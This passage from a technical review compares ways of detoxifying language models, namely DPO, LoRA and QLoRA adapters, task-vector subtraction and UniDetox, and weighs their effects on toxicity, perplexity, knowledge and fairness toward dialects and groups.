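- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before training.
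- m is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the non-toxic continuation.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

At the start, the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the non-toxic continuation and divides the probability of the toxic one by ten. Then m = log 20, or about 3.0. The loss falls to 0.55 if β is 0.1 and to 0.20 if β is 0.5.

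A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off. For σ(βm) to reach 0.9, the odds between the two continuations must change by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is 81 for β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. Over a continuation of 20 tokens, the larger factor comes to only three per token.

The gradient shows how DPO relates to subtraction:

∇loss = −β σ(−βm) [∇log π_θ(y₊|x) − ∇log π_θ(y₋|x)]

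The first step is a tiny contrastive vector that moves the weights equally towards predicting the non-toxic text and away from predicting the toxic text. As the margin m grows, the factor σ(−βm) approaches zero and the updates shrink. Gradient ascent on toxic comments has no such factor to limit its updates, which is why it could destroy GPT-2.

But the loss depends only on the difference between the two continuations. If the non-toxic one becomes half as probable and the toxic one a fortieth as probable, m is again log 20, although the model now predicts the non-toxic text worse. A developer can guard against this by adding an ordinary next-token loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of DPO for questions about company filings, adds such a supervised term. It also divides each log probability by the number of tokens so that long answers don't dominate.

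LoRA suits DPO because switching the adapter off gives back the original model, which serves as the reference model, so no second copy is needed in memory. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO, unlike the reinforcement-learning method PPO, doesn't need the model to generate new text during training.

DPO and next-token training are hard to compare from published tables, which can mix results with different baselines. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 Large as 0.385 before any edit, 0.180 after DPO and 0.428 after domain-adaptive training, which makes next-token training on clean text appear to increase toxicity. But Niu and colleagues list the same 0.428 result beside an unedited score of 0.527. If 0.385 is the right baseline for DPO, DPO lowered the score by 53%, while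 domain-adaptive training lowered it by 19% from 0.527.

### English pairs and 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li and colleagues trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, about 1,000 prompts that professionals either translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote to draw out culture-specific abuse.

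They fully fine-tuned the two smallest models and used QLoRA for the other four. QLoRA is LoRA on a compressed model. It rounds each frozen weight to one of 16 levels, so that it can be stored in 4 bits instead of 16, and converts it back for calculations. Training changes only the matrices B and A, which stay in higher precision. A model with eight billion weights then takes about 4 GB instead of 16 GB, plus a little for the adapter.

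| Model | Training | Toxicity probability, before → after | Generation perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | Full | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | Full | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | QLoRA | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | QLoRA | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | QLoRA | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
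| Aya-23, 8 billion | QLoRA | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

If the 25 texts for each prompt were independent, the share of toxic texts would have fallen from about 2.5% to 0.16% in mGPT and from about 4.0% to 0.9% in Llama 3.

Transfer between languages was uneven, and in mGPT toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues measured each language's alignment with English by testing whether the model's internal representation of a sentence could identify its English translation. Across languages, this accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity. They attribute the transfer to hidden units that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and promote toxic words in several at once. Training on English makes these units less active across languages, though the toxic directions the units write may remain in the weights.

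The models with QLoRA adapters stayed more toxic than the fully trained ones. Li and colleagues suspected that the adapters had too few trainable weights, less than 2% of the total, so they trained BLOOM-1.7B both ways with the same settings and number of steps. The QLoRA version again stayed more toxic.

This comparison is probably unfair to QLoRA, because "the same settings" included a learning rate of 0.00001. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, and Zhang and colleagues used a much higher one for their toxic adapters. The result therefore shows that the adapter learned more slowly, but not necessarily that it could learn less. However, the larger models trained for up to 20 epochs, until their validation loss stopped improving, and still ended up more toxic. Repeating the BLOOM-1.7B test with the best learning rate for each method would show whether the learning rate explains the difference.

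### Why cleaner continuations look less fluent

Perplexity rose in all six models. Li and colleagues tried five learning rates on mGPT, from 1e-7 to 1e-5, and found that higher rates led to lower toxicity but higher generation perplexity. At first sight, this suggests that detoxification damages the model's writing.

But part of the rise comes from how the test works. The scoring model measures how predictable each continuation is given the prompt, and about 40% of the RTP-LX prompts contain toxic words. When a prompt contains the start of a threat, the most predictable continuation is the rest of the threat. In one example, a prompt breaks off in the middle of a threat to kill gay people. The original mGPT continued with another threat, while the trained model wrote a conciliatory quotation and attributed it to a press release. The trained model's continuation is better, but it is less predictable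 given the prompt.

A single surprising token can account for a rise of this size. If a change of subject makes one token in 20 a hundred times less probable, perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/20), or 1.26, which would take mGPT from 18.7 to 23.6, almost exactly the observed value. The writing may still be damaged, however. Measuring the perplexity of the same models on harmless prompts, which don't call for a change of subject, would separate the two explanations.

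Li and colleagues tested BLOOM-7.1B in four languages and found that its accuracy on three multilingual tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed after training. But the output of the Llama and Aya models became less varied. The share of distinct word pairs in Aya-23's continuations fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which suggests that the model was reusing a few safe ways to continue.

DPO pairs can also teach a model not to answer hostility with hostility. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran simulated discussions between language models twice, once with a hostile first speaker and once with a constructive one. They then trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the reply from the constructive version even after the hostile opening. They expect this training to reduce the model's tendency to match a hostile tone. They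 don't expect it to be enough alone, because the abuse stays in the transcript and can carry over into the summaries that the models use as memory, so their full system also cleans the transcript and the memory.

### Three hundred neutral sentences

Pairs are expensive to collect in most languages. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried cheaper data, training adapters to predict the next token in 300 neutral sentences from one language. For all four of their models, they trained LoRA adapters on Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish sentences and tested each adapter in all seven languages.

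The sentences come from a multilingual version of ParaDetox, which pairs each toxic sentence with a polite paraphrase. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses three LoRA adapters to rewrite users' toxic Tatar sentences politely. This is a different task from making a model's own output non-toxic, because a model can rewrite sentences well and still generate abusive text itself. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), a LoRA adapter did no better than lighter detoxification methods, even with the full English collection of over 10,000 pairs.

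In the test, Beniwal and colleagues asked each model to complete 100 toxic and 100 neutral sentences per language. The table gives the average Perspective score as a percentage, and the perplexity measured by the model itself. The "after" values are averages over the seven training languages, calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, neutral prompts | Perplexity, toxic text | Perplexity, neutral text |
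|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23.3 → 22.6 | 10.5 → 17.2 | 35.8 → 45.6 | 35.0 → 45.8 |
| Aya-23 8B | 23.0 → 22.7 | 12.4 → 17.3 | 28.1 → 33.5 | 26.5 → 33.5 |
| mT5-Large | 26.3 → 9.7 | 9.9 → 6.4 | 141.6 → 99.8 | 69.8 → 102.1 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 19.9 → 16.1 | 10.4 → 14.9 | 141.2 → 48.1 | 78.0 → 26.6 |

Only mT5 became much less toxic, and its perplexity on neutral text rose by almost half. Its overall perplexity on toxic text fell only because of one language, where it started at 662, and it rose in the other six. The two Aya models were about as toxic as before on toxic prompts, and they and BLOOM became clearly more toxic on neutral prompts, possibly because the neutral sentences are paraphrases of abuse. These paraphrases keep the subjects and some of the hostility of the originals, so they may be less harmless than what these models normally write.

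The averages don't show how much results differed between training languages. Training on Spanish lowered Aya Expanse's toxicity on toxic prompts the most, from 23.3 to 12.7, but raised its perplexity from 35.8 to 115.2 on toxic text and from 35.0 to 123.0 on neutral text. German lowered toxicity almost as much, to 13.6, and also lowered perplexity on both kinds of text. Chinese raised toxicity to 33.4. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that a small amount of data can detoxify a model effectively, at least across similar languages, but their results support this only for some combinations of model and language. They also list English among the successful training languages, with a fall of 2.34 points, but in their table that figure is for Arabic, and English raised toxicity by 1.97 points.

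Like Li and colleagues, they trained adapters for the seven-billion-weight BLOOM on English alone. DPO on 24,576 pairs lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.139 to 0.054, while training on the 300 neutral sentences raised it from 0.199 to 0.203. The experiments differ too much in prompts and amount of data to credit the better result to the pairs alone, but this evidence suggests that a few hundred neutral sentences are a poor substitute for them.

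### Direct training compared with subtraction

In the most direct comparison, *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested training text rather than adapters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then sampled text to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the toxic one does. To keep the text readable, they excluded tokens that are improbable under the original model. They then fine-tuned several models on this text.

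To first order, this training imitates subtraction. If τ is the toxic vector, the difference in log probability that guides the sampling is

log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₊τ(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p_θ(x)

A training step on the text x moves the weights along ∇log p_θ(x), so the highest-scoring text is the one whose training step points most strongly away from τ. This argument applies only to GPT-2 XL, because its toxic vector has no meaning in a network with different weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether the text also works on other models.

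Lu and colleagues compared this method with subtracting a separate toxic vector from each model. The toxicity probabilities below are for prompts about people with disabilities, a group they had left out of the toxic training data. They used LLaMA2-7B to compute the perplexity of the generated text.

| Model and edit | Toxicity probability | Generation perplexity | Distinct word pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
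| OPT-6.7B, unedited | 82% | 17.3 | 0.41 | 34.4% |
| Subtraction | 56% | 25.9 | 0.44 | 30.7% |
| Training, lower learning rate | 56% | 16.6 | 0.38 | 34.1% |
| Training, higher learning rate | 17% | 10.6 | 0.27 | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B, unedited | 53% | 10.7 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| Subtraction | 47% | 32.7 | 0.43 | 29.9% |
| Training, lower learning rate | 39% | 31.6 | 0.33 | 33.6% |
| Training, higher learning rate | 27% | 7.9 | 0.23 | 34.0% |
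| LLaMA2-7B, unedited | 49% | 8.6 | 0.42 | 41.7% |
| Subtraction | 47% | 9.4 | 0.42 | 41.0% |
| Training, lower learning rate | 45% | 9.0 | 0.39 | 37.3% |
| Training, higher learning rate | 26% | 7.7 | 0.24 | 36.3% |

At the higher learning rate, training removed far more toxicity than subtraction in every model. However, the models also became more repetitive, with far fewer distinct word pairs, so their very low perplexities are not a good sign. The fairest comparison is OPT at the lower rate, where toxicity is 56% with both methods and training did better on both perplexity and MMLU. On LLaMA2, neither subtraction nor training at the lower rate removed much toxicity, and subtraction preserved more knowledge.

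Training was also easier to set up. Lu and colleagues chose the training settings once, on GPT-2 XL, and reused them, while subtraction needed a different λ for each model. With λ = 0.14, subtraction gave a perplexity of 26 on OPT, 73 on LLaMA2 and 276 on Falcon. But changing λ doesn't require retraining, so it is quicker to tune than a learning rate.

For LoRA, the two approaches can only be compared across studies. In *Reveal and Release*, subtracting a toxic adapter from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lowered expected maximum toxicity by 39% on challenging prompts. Li and colleagues used DPO with QLoRA on the base version of Llama 3 and lowered it by 51%, averaged over 17 languages. The models, prompts and languages all differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that DPO works better. The effects on perplexity are even harder to compare, because *Reveal and Release* reports reference perplexity and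 Li and colleagues report generation perplexity.

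## Effects on perplexity and abilities elsewhere

Subtracting a toxic vector changes a model's predictions on all text, and most experiments measure the damage on ordinary text only by perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Increases in perplexity are hard to compare across models because an extra half-point matters less when a model starts at 25 than when it starts at 5.

The change in loss is easier to compare. A model's loss per token is the logarithm of its perplexity, so

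added loss = log(perplexity after / perplexity before)

The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average loss in nats per token. When GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, its loss rose by log(16.9/16.4) = 0.030 nats per token, so it gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. Over a 100-token paragraph this adds up to 3 nats, which makes the paragraph about 20 times less probable.

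### Added loss per token

The table converts the reference perplexities from the main subtraction experiments. Each toxicity rate is the share of outputs that scored above 0.8 on Detoxify.

| Model and source | Edit | λ | Toxicity rate | Reference perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, Ilharco and colleagues | Full fine-tuning subtracted | Largest within limit | 4.8% → 0.8% | 16.4 → 16.9 | 0.030 |
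| GPT-2 Medium, same source | Full fine-tuning subtracted | Largest within limit | 4.3% → 1.8% | 18.5 → 18.9 | 0.021 |
| GPT-2 Small, same source | Full fine-tuning subtracted | Largest within limit | 3.7% → 2.5% | 25.2 → 25.3 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2 Large, Zhang and colleagues | Full fine-tuning subtracted | 0.5 | 5.8% → 2.0% | 16.44 → 16.94 | 0.030 |
| GPT-2 Large, same source | LoRA subtracted | 1 | 5.8% → 0.1% | 16.44 → 16.67 | 0.014 |
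| GPT-2 Large, same source | (IA)³ subtracted | 0.6 | 5.8% → 0.9% | 16.44 → 16.92 | 0.029 |
| OPT-1.3B, Gao and colleagues | LoRA subtracted | 0.6 | 15.5% → 1.0% | 12.52 → 16.65 | 0.285 |
| OPT-1.3B, same source | Same, with non-toxic vector added | 0.6 | 15.5% → 1.0% | 12.52 → 12.68 | 0.013 |
| OPT-1.3B, same source | Ethos | 0.6 | 15.5% → 0.0% | 12.52 → 12.59 | 0.006 |
| Alpaca-7B, same source | Ethos without filter | 0.5 | 10.5% → 6.0% | 5.265 → 5.259 | −0.001 |
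| Alpaca-7B, same source | Ethos without filter | 1 | 10.5% → 6.0% | 5.265 → 5.273 | 0.002 |
| Alpaca-7B, same source | Ethos | 0.5 | 10.5% → 5.0% | 5.265 → 5.258 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca-7B, same source | Ethos | 1 | 10.5% → 5.5% | 5.265 → 5.269 | 0.001 |

The increase in loss doesn't track the amount of toxicity removed. Subtracting a LoRA adapter eliminated nearly all toxic output from both GPT-2 Large and OPT-1.3B, but loss rose about 20 times as much in OPT-1.3B. The same λ can also raise loss by very different amounts within one model family. At λ = 0.6, loss rose by only 0.08 and 0.09 nats in the two smaller OPT models.

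Some newer models did worse than any in the table. In the *Reveal and Release* experiments, plain subtraction raised the average loss per token by 0.37 nats for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 3.27 nats for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so Mistral gave the correct token on average one twenty-sixth of its former probability.

Comparisons between rows need some care because the toxicity rates measure different things. The GPT-2 and OPT models continued a single provocative prompt, while Alpaca answered 200 instructions, half of them harmless. LLaMA models also divide text into tokens differently from GPT-2, so a nat per token isn't exactly the same loss per word for both. The rule for choosing λ could account for much of the twentyfold difference between GPT-2 and OPT, which neither of these problems could explain.

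### Choosing λ by perplexity

Ilharco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both limited the rise in perplexity to half a point. Their results therefore show how much subtraction can reduce toxicity within that limit, but very little about how much it raises perplexity. Three of the four edits to GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by almost exactly half a point, as we would expect if the limit determined λ. With a limit of one point, they would probably have raised it by about one point and reduced toxicity further.

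Gao and colleagues instead compared their methods at the same λ, with no limit on perplexity. Under the half-point limit, they would have had to stop plain subtraction on OPT-1.3B at a perplexity of 13.0. The difference between 0.030 and 0.285 nats is therefore partly due to the different ways of choosing λ, and is weak evidence that OPT is more fragile than GPT-2.

Half a point is also a different amount of damage in each model:

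| Model | Starting perplexity | Added loss at the half-point limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 25.2 | 0.020 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 0.030 |
| OPT-1.3B | 12.5 | 0.039 |
| Alpaca-7B | 5.27 | 0.091 |

The rule would allow more than four times as much damage to Alpaca-7B as to GPT-2 Small, and it gets looser as models get better at prediction. Ilharco and colleagues used a relative limit for their image models, requiring each edited model to keep at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. A fixed limit on added loss, such as 0.03 nats, would serve the same purpose for language models.

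GPT-2 Small's weak result may also come partly from the coarse grid of values for λ. Ilharco and colleagues tried λ in steps of 0.1, and at the chosen value the model's perplexity rose by only about 0.1 points, when the rule allowed 0.5. Unless λ was already 1, the next step must have exceeded the limit. If the added loss grows with the square of λ, going from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples it, while going from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies it by only 2.25. A jump from about 0.1 points to more than 0.5 therefore suggests that λ was only about 0.1, though this is a rough inference because the loss may rise more steeply. A value between the two steps might have removed more toxicity and stayed within the limit.

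The choice of λ also depends on which side effect the developer limits. Hu and colleagues limited repetition and had to keep λ at 0.4 or below for plain subtraction. A measure used to choose λ is no longer an independent check on the edit, because the developer has already rejected every λ that fails it. A fair estimate of the damage therefore requires a test that wasn't used to choose λ.

### What an average over Wikipedia can hide

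An average loss increase of 0.03 nats per token could mean that every token became 3% less probable, or that one token in 100 became 20 times less probable while the rest stayed the same. The two models would have the same perplexity but could behave very differently, particularly if the tokens that became much less probable were the ones that carry the facts in a sentence.

Multi-step reasoning can also magnify a small loss. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It solves 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of such problems. If an edit lowers the chance of a correct step to 97%, the model solves only 54%. The added loss on the tokens that decide each step is log(0.99/0.97) = 0.020 nats, which is well within the limit for GPT-2 Large. Wikipedia articles contain few worked problems, so the average loss on them might not rise by even that much.

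In the control tests on LLaMA-2-7B, plain subtraction left performance on school mathematics intact but lowered the score on BBH's reasoning problems by almost a quarter. The same edit apparently raised reference perplexity from 6.10 to 7.69, or 0.23 nats. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have known that something was wrong, but not that reasoning had declined most.

This is the clearest case in which researchers measured both reference perplexity and other abilities after plain subtraction. But perplexity rose by three times the half-point limit, so we can't tell from this case whether a weaker edit would have preserved the model's reasoning. Neither of the GPT-2 studies tested other abilities.

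Editing Alpaca-7B hardly changed its perplexity, and Gao and colleagues found little change in its other abilities, so both stayed steady in at least one case. However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction, because the edit also adds an instruction adapter that could make up for some of the harm.

Subtracting a task vector may also damage abilities unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that forgetting worked least well for car models and scenes, and wondered whether these tasks overlapped with ImageNet, their control task. They repeated the measurement without ImageNet's wheeled vehicle categories for the car task, and without its structures and geological formations for the scene task. Accuracy on the remaining categories after subtraction was 72.5% and 72.4%, almost the same as on the full set, so the loss also affected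 unrelated categories. An equivalent test for toxicity would compare perplexity on Wikipedia articles about racism and insults with perplexity on articles about geology.

### Knowledge and fluency in the UniDetox experiments

Lu and colleagues measured generation perplexity and MMLU accuracy on five models after plain task vector subtraction. Subtraction was a baseline for UniDetox, their method of fine-tuning on detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL.

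The detoxifying text has only 640 samples of up to 256 tokens each. Training runs for 3,000 steps at the higher learning rate or 5,000 at the lower one, with eight samples per step, so a model trains on each sample about 38 or 63 times. Because every model uses the same text, the toxic fine-tuning and detoxification together took about 4.4 hours on one GPU. Making a separate toxic version of each of the four main models for subtraction took 23.5 hours.

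Lu and colleagues compared UniDetox with these baselines:

- A short or long instruction before each prompt, asking for respectful text.
- Fine-tuning on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL, without using the toxic model to select it.
- LM-Steer, which learns a matrix W from toxic text and changes each word's internal vector from e to e − εWe.
- DExperts, which runs the original and toxic models together and chooses each token using (1 + β) log p_base − β log p_toxic.
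- Plain subtraction of a toxic vector.

DExperts is the most useful comparison for weight subtraction. Both methods need a toxic version of the model, but DExperts subtracts that model's predictions and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the toxicity probability for prompts about people with disabilities, and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Weights subtracted | DExperts | MMLU, unedited | Weights subtracted | DExperts |
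|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 38% | 35% | 32.1% | 29.9% | 30.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 82% | 56% | 65% | 34.4% | 30.7% | 35.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 39.3% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49% | 47% | 35% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 26% | 16% | 18% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 43.8% |

The losses on MMLU are worse than they look because each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Falcon started 14.3 points above that level and ended 4.9 points above it. Subtraction therefore removed about two-thirds of the knowledge that the test can detect, while toxicity fell by six points. By the same calculation, OPT lost 39% of its margin above 25%, GPT-2 XL lost 30% and LLaMA2-7B lost only 4%.

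DExperts cut Falcon's toxicity by more than half, and Falcon lost only a tenth of its margin on MMLU. Since DExperts also used a toxic model, this suggests that most of the damage came from changing the weights. But DExperts removed less toxicity from OPT, and it has to run two models for every token. LM-Steer was even less consistent. It lowered Falcon's toxicity to 32% but left OPT's almost unchanged at 78%, and OPT's MMLU accuracy still fell to 30.8%.

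LLaMA2-7B kept its knowledge largely because subtraction changed it so little. The model's toxicity probability was 27% both before and after the edit when Lu and colleagues rescored the outputs with Perspective. They had chosen a λ of only 0.04 for this model, compared with 0.09 for Falcon and 0.14 for OPT.

These values are much smaller than the 0.5 and 0.6 in the GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B experiments, but the effect of λ depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Lu and colleagues trained on 25,150 hateful texts for three epochs in batches of four, or about 19,000 steps. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on about 32,000 toxic comments for five epochs in batches of 32 takes about 5,000 steps at the same learning rate. The longer training probably produced a longer vector, so the same λ would move the weights further.

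Subtraction worked best on the chat version of LLaMA2. Toxicity fell by more than a third, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Generation perplexity rose from 3.8 to 6.7, but chat models already write unusually predictable text, and 6.7 is still below the base model's 8.6. UniDetox did much worse on this model. At the lower learning rate, it raised toxicity to 30% and cut MMLU accuracy to 34.6%. At the higher rate, toxicity fell to 13%, but accuracy was only 36.3%. Training a chat model for thousands of steps on 640 samples of plain text may have undone part of its instruction training, which subtraction largely left in place.

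### A more generous perplexity limit

Lu and colleagues also used perplexity to choose λ, but with a very different limit. They allowed each baseline a generation perplexity up to 10% above the highest that UniDetox produced on the same model at either learning rate. They meant this to make the comparison fair, but it bases each baseline's limit on UniDetox's worst perplexity.

On Falcon, UniDetox at the lower learning rate raised perplexity from 10.7 to 31.6. The rule therefore allowed subtraction a perplexity of up to about 34.8, and the chosen edit reached 32.7. An edit that raised perplexity this much would have been unacceptable in the GPT-2 experiments. Falcon's heavy knowledge loss is therefore evidence of what subtraction does under a very generous limit, but it doesn't establish that a careful edit to Falcon would lose as much knowledge.

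The perplexity limit also depended on a UniDetox setting that subtraction doesn't use. When choosing each token of the detoxifying text, UniDetox excludes those with less than a tenth of the probability of the original model's most likely token. When Lu and colleagues lowered this cut-off to a twentieth, Falcon's perplexity after UniDetox training was only 14.9. With that setting, the same rule would have limited perplexity after subtraction to about 16.4 and required a smaller λ.

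For OPT, the reported perplexities don't fit the rule. UniDetox's highest perplexity was 16.6, which should have limited the baselines to about 18.2, but subtraction reached 25.9 and DExperts 28.2. Lu and colleagues tuned on validation prompts and reported results on test prompts, but it would be surprising if that alone caused such a large gap. OPT's drop on MMLU may therefore be partly due to a stronger edit than they intended.

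UniDetox's own low perplexities have a different problem, because the method seems to teach models to imitate news reports. The most characteristic words of its training text include "Mr", "said", "Ms" and "Wednesday", which are typical of newspapers. When Lu and colleagues prompted the trained models with a remark about prejudice against bisexual people, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B both produced the same continuation, about a new study "released Wednesday" concerning nearly half of Americans. A model that answers a provocative remark with a made-up news story is unlikely to write abuse, but such text is also easy to predict, which lowers generation perplexity.

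The selected text also differed politically from ordinary GPT-2 text. A classifier labelled 45% of it left-leaning and 30% right-leaning, compared with 51% and 23% of the ordinary samples. Lu and colleagues regard this as a reduction in political bias. It also suggests that choosing text against a toxic model affects more than toxicity. Neither perplexity nor MMLU would detect such a change.

### Whose text becomes harder to predict

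Wikipedia is written in edited, standard English. A developer who checks for damage only on Wikipedia text can't tell whether the model has become worse at other kinds of English, or at harmless text about the people abusive comments target.

There is a good reason to expect such damage from a toxic vector. In Civil Comments, raters found 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality toxic, against 8% of all comments. By Bayes' rule,

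P(mention | toxic) / P(mention) = P(toxic | mention) / P(toxic) = 0.28 / 0.08 = 3.5

Toxic comments are 3.5 times as likely to mention homosexuality as comments in general. The ratio may differ for comments with scores above 0.8, which the subtraction experiments used, but those comments probably also mention homosexuality more often than comments in general. Fine-tuning on them makes both insults and words for gay people more probable, and subtraction makes both less probable.

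Other detoxification methods do cause this kind of harm. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several of them to GPT-2, including further training on clean text and steering during generation. The detoxified models lost more of their ability on African-American English than on the English typical of white Americans, and more on text that mentions minority groups than on other text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to toxicity datasets in which features of a dialect, or the name of a group, often occur with a toxic label. A detoxification method can then learn to avoid the dialect or the name.

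Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that simple methods, such as filtering the training data, greatly improved automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at predicting texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. When the classifier still gave a high toxicity score to text from a strongly detoxified model, human raters often disagreed. Some of what further detoxification removes may therefore be harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

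Neither team tested task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced a year later. None of the subtraction experiments in the table above measured perplexity separately by dialect or by the group a text mentions, so whether subtraction has the same effect is unknown.

The usual limit on perplexity would not prevent an edit from making a model much worse at African-American English. Suppose the dialect makes up 1% of the tokens in a test set, and an edit adds 1 nat of loss per token there but only 0.02 nats elsewhere. Perplexity on the dialect is then multiplied by 2.7, but the average loss rises by only 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298 nats, which is just within the limit of a half-point rise in perplexity for GPT-2 Large. WikiText-103 probably contains even less of the dialect, so the harm could be greater and still go unnoticed.

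Adding a non-toxic vector, which almost eliminated the damage to OPT-1.3B's predictions of Wikipedia, might not help with group names and dialect words. If these words are more frequent in the toxic comments than in the clean ones, the two vectors' effects on them don't cancel, and the edit would still lower their probability. A developer could reduce the problem by choosing clean comments that mention the same groups as often as the toxic ones do.

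A direct test would take little compute because it needs no new training. A researcher could take an existing toxic vector and, for each λ, compute the added loss on matched sentences in two dialects and on harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name. The limit on perplexity could then apply to the worst-affected group instead of the average.

The closest existing work, *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025), studied classifiers that detect hate speech or toxic comments and classifiers that judge age from photographs. Its main language experiment used LLaMA2-7B and 6,898 short texts labelled for gender or race. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the texts for each group, added the resulting task vectors with a single λ, and compared the result with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

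They used two measures of fairness. Demographic parity difference compares how often the classifier flags texts from different groups. If it flags 30% of the texts in one group and 20% in another, the difference is 10 percentage points. Equalized odds difference compares how often the classifier catches hate speech in each group and how often it wrongly flags harmless texts. The second measure is more informative when the groups receive different amounts of abuse, because even a perfect classifier would then flag them at different rates.

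With the λ that gave the best training accuracy (0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race), the classifier was not consistently less fair with task vectors than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Some groups did better and others slightly worse. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 1 and found that adjusting it could substantially reduce the differences between groups with little loss of accuracy. They also added extra weight changes from the groups that the fully fine-tuned classifier served worst, and concluded that this allows targeted adjustments.

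The evidence for the smallest groups is limited. Only 114 of the texts carry the label for non-binary people and 138 the one for Pacific Islanders. Even if the researchers had tested on all 114, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of almost four percentage points. The real test sets must have been smaller, because some of the texts about these groups were used for training.

These results don't apply directly to detoxification. The experiments add vectors to improve a classifier, whereas detoxification subtracts one to change what a model writes, and a classifier's fairness is weak evidence of how well a language model predicts a dialect. The results are still relevant because they show that the choice of λ can affect groups differently while overall accuracy barely changes.

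## Whether toxicity is removed or suppressed

After Zhang and colleagues subtracted a LoRA adapter from GPT-2 Large, the model wrote one toxic text in 1,000. A toxicity rate can't show whether the edit erased what the model had learned about abuse or only made the model less likely to use it.

### Three meanings of "removed"

A developer who says that an edit removed toxicity could mean any of these:

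1. Toxic output is rare on the test prompts.
2. Toxic output is rare on any prompt.
3. The model no longer has the capacity for toxic output.

Generating texts and scoring them, as all the detoxification studies do, is enough to support the claim about test prompts. But a model can pass this test and still be fully capable of producing toxic text. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated an experiment with DExperts, which uses two helper models to adjust GPT-2's word choices. All the continuations of their test prompts scored below 0.5 on Perspective, yet GPT-2's own weights were unchanged.

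The claim about any prompt is much harder to support. If a model writes no toxic texts in 1,000, its true rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for prompts chosen in the same way. A developer would also need to test prompts unlike those used for tuning, including prompts found by searching for ones that provoke abuse. Some studies did part of this. Ilharco and colleagues added the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to their tests. Lu and colleagues tested prompts about groups they had left out of the toxic training data, and concluded that subtraction and the three other methods they compared all generalized well to these groups. No subtraction experiment on toxicity included a search for prompts that would defeat the edit. The claim is also too strong if taken literally, because a model that can copy text can repeat an insult when a user asks it to.

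A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can write anything, including abuse. It is therefore more useful to define the capacity for abuse by how easily the behaviour comes back after an edit. If the edit erased that capacity, the model should need about as much training to become toxic as a similar model that never learned abuse.

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, apply a standard of this kind, mainly to image classifiers. They compare a model's outputs and internal features with those of their ideal, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Methods that train a model on false labels failed the internal comparison, because the features of the images the model was meant to forget remained cleanly separable.

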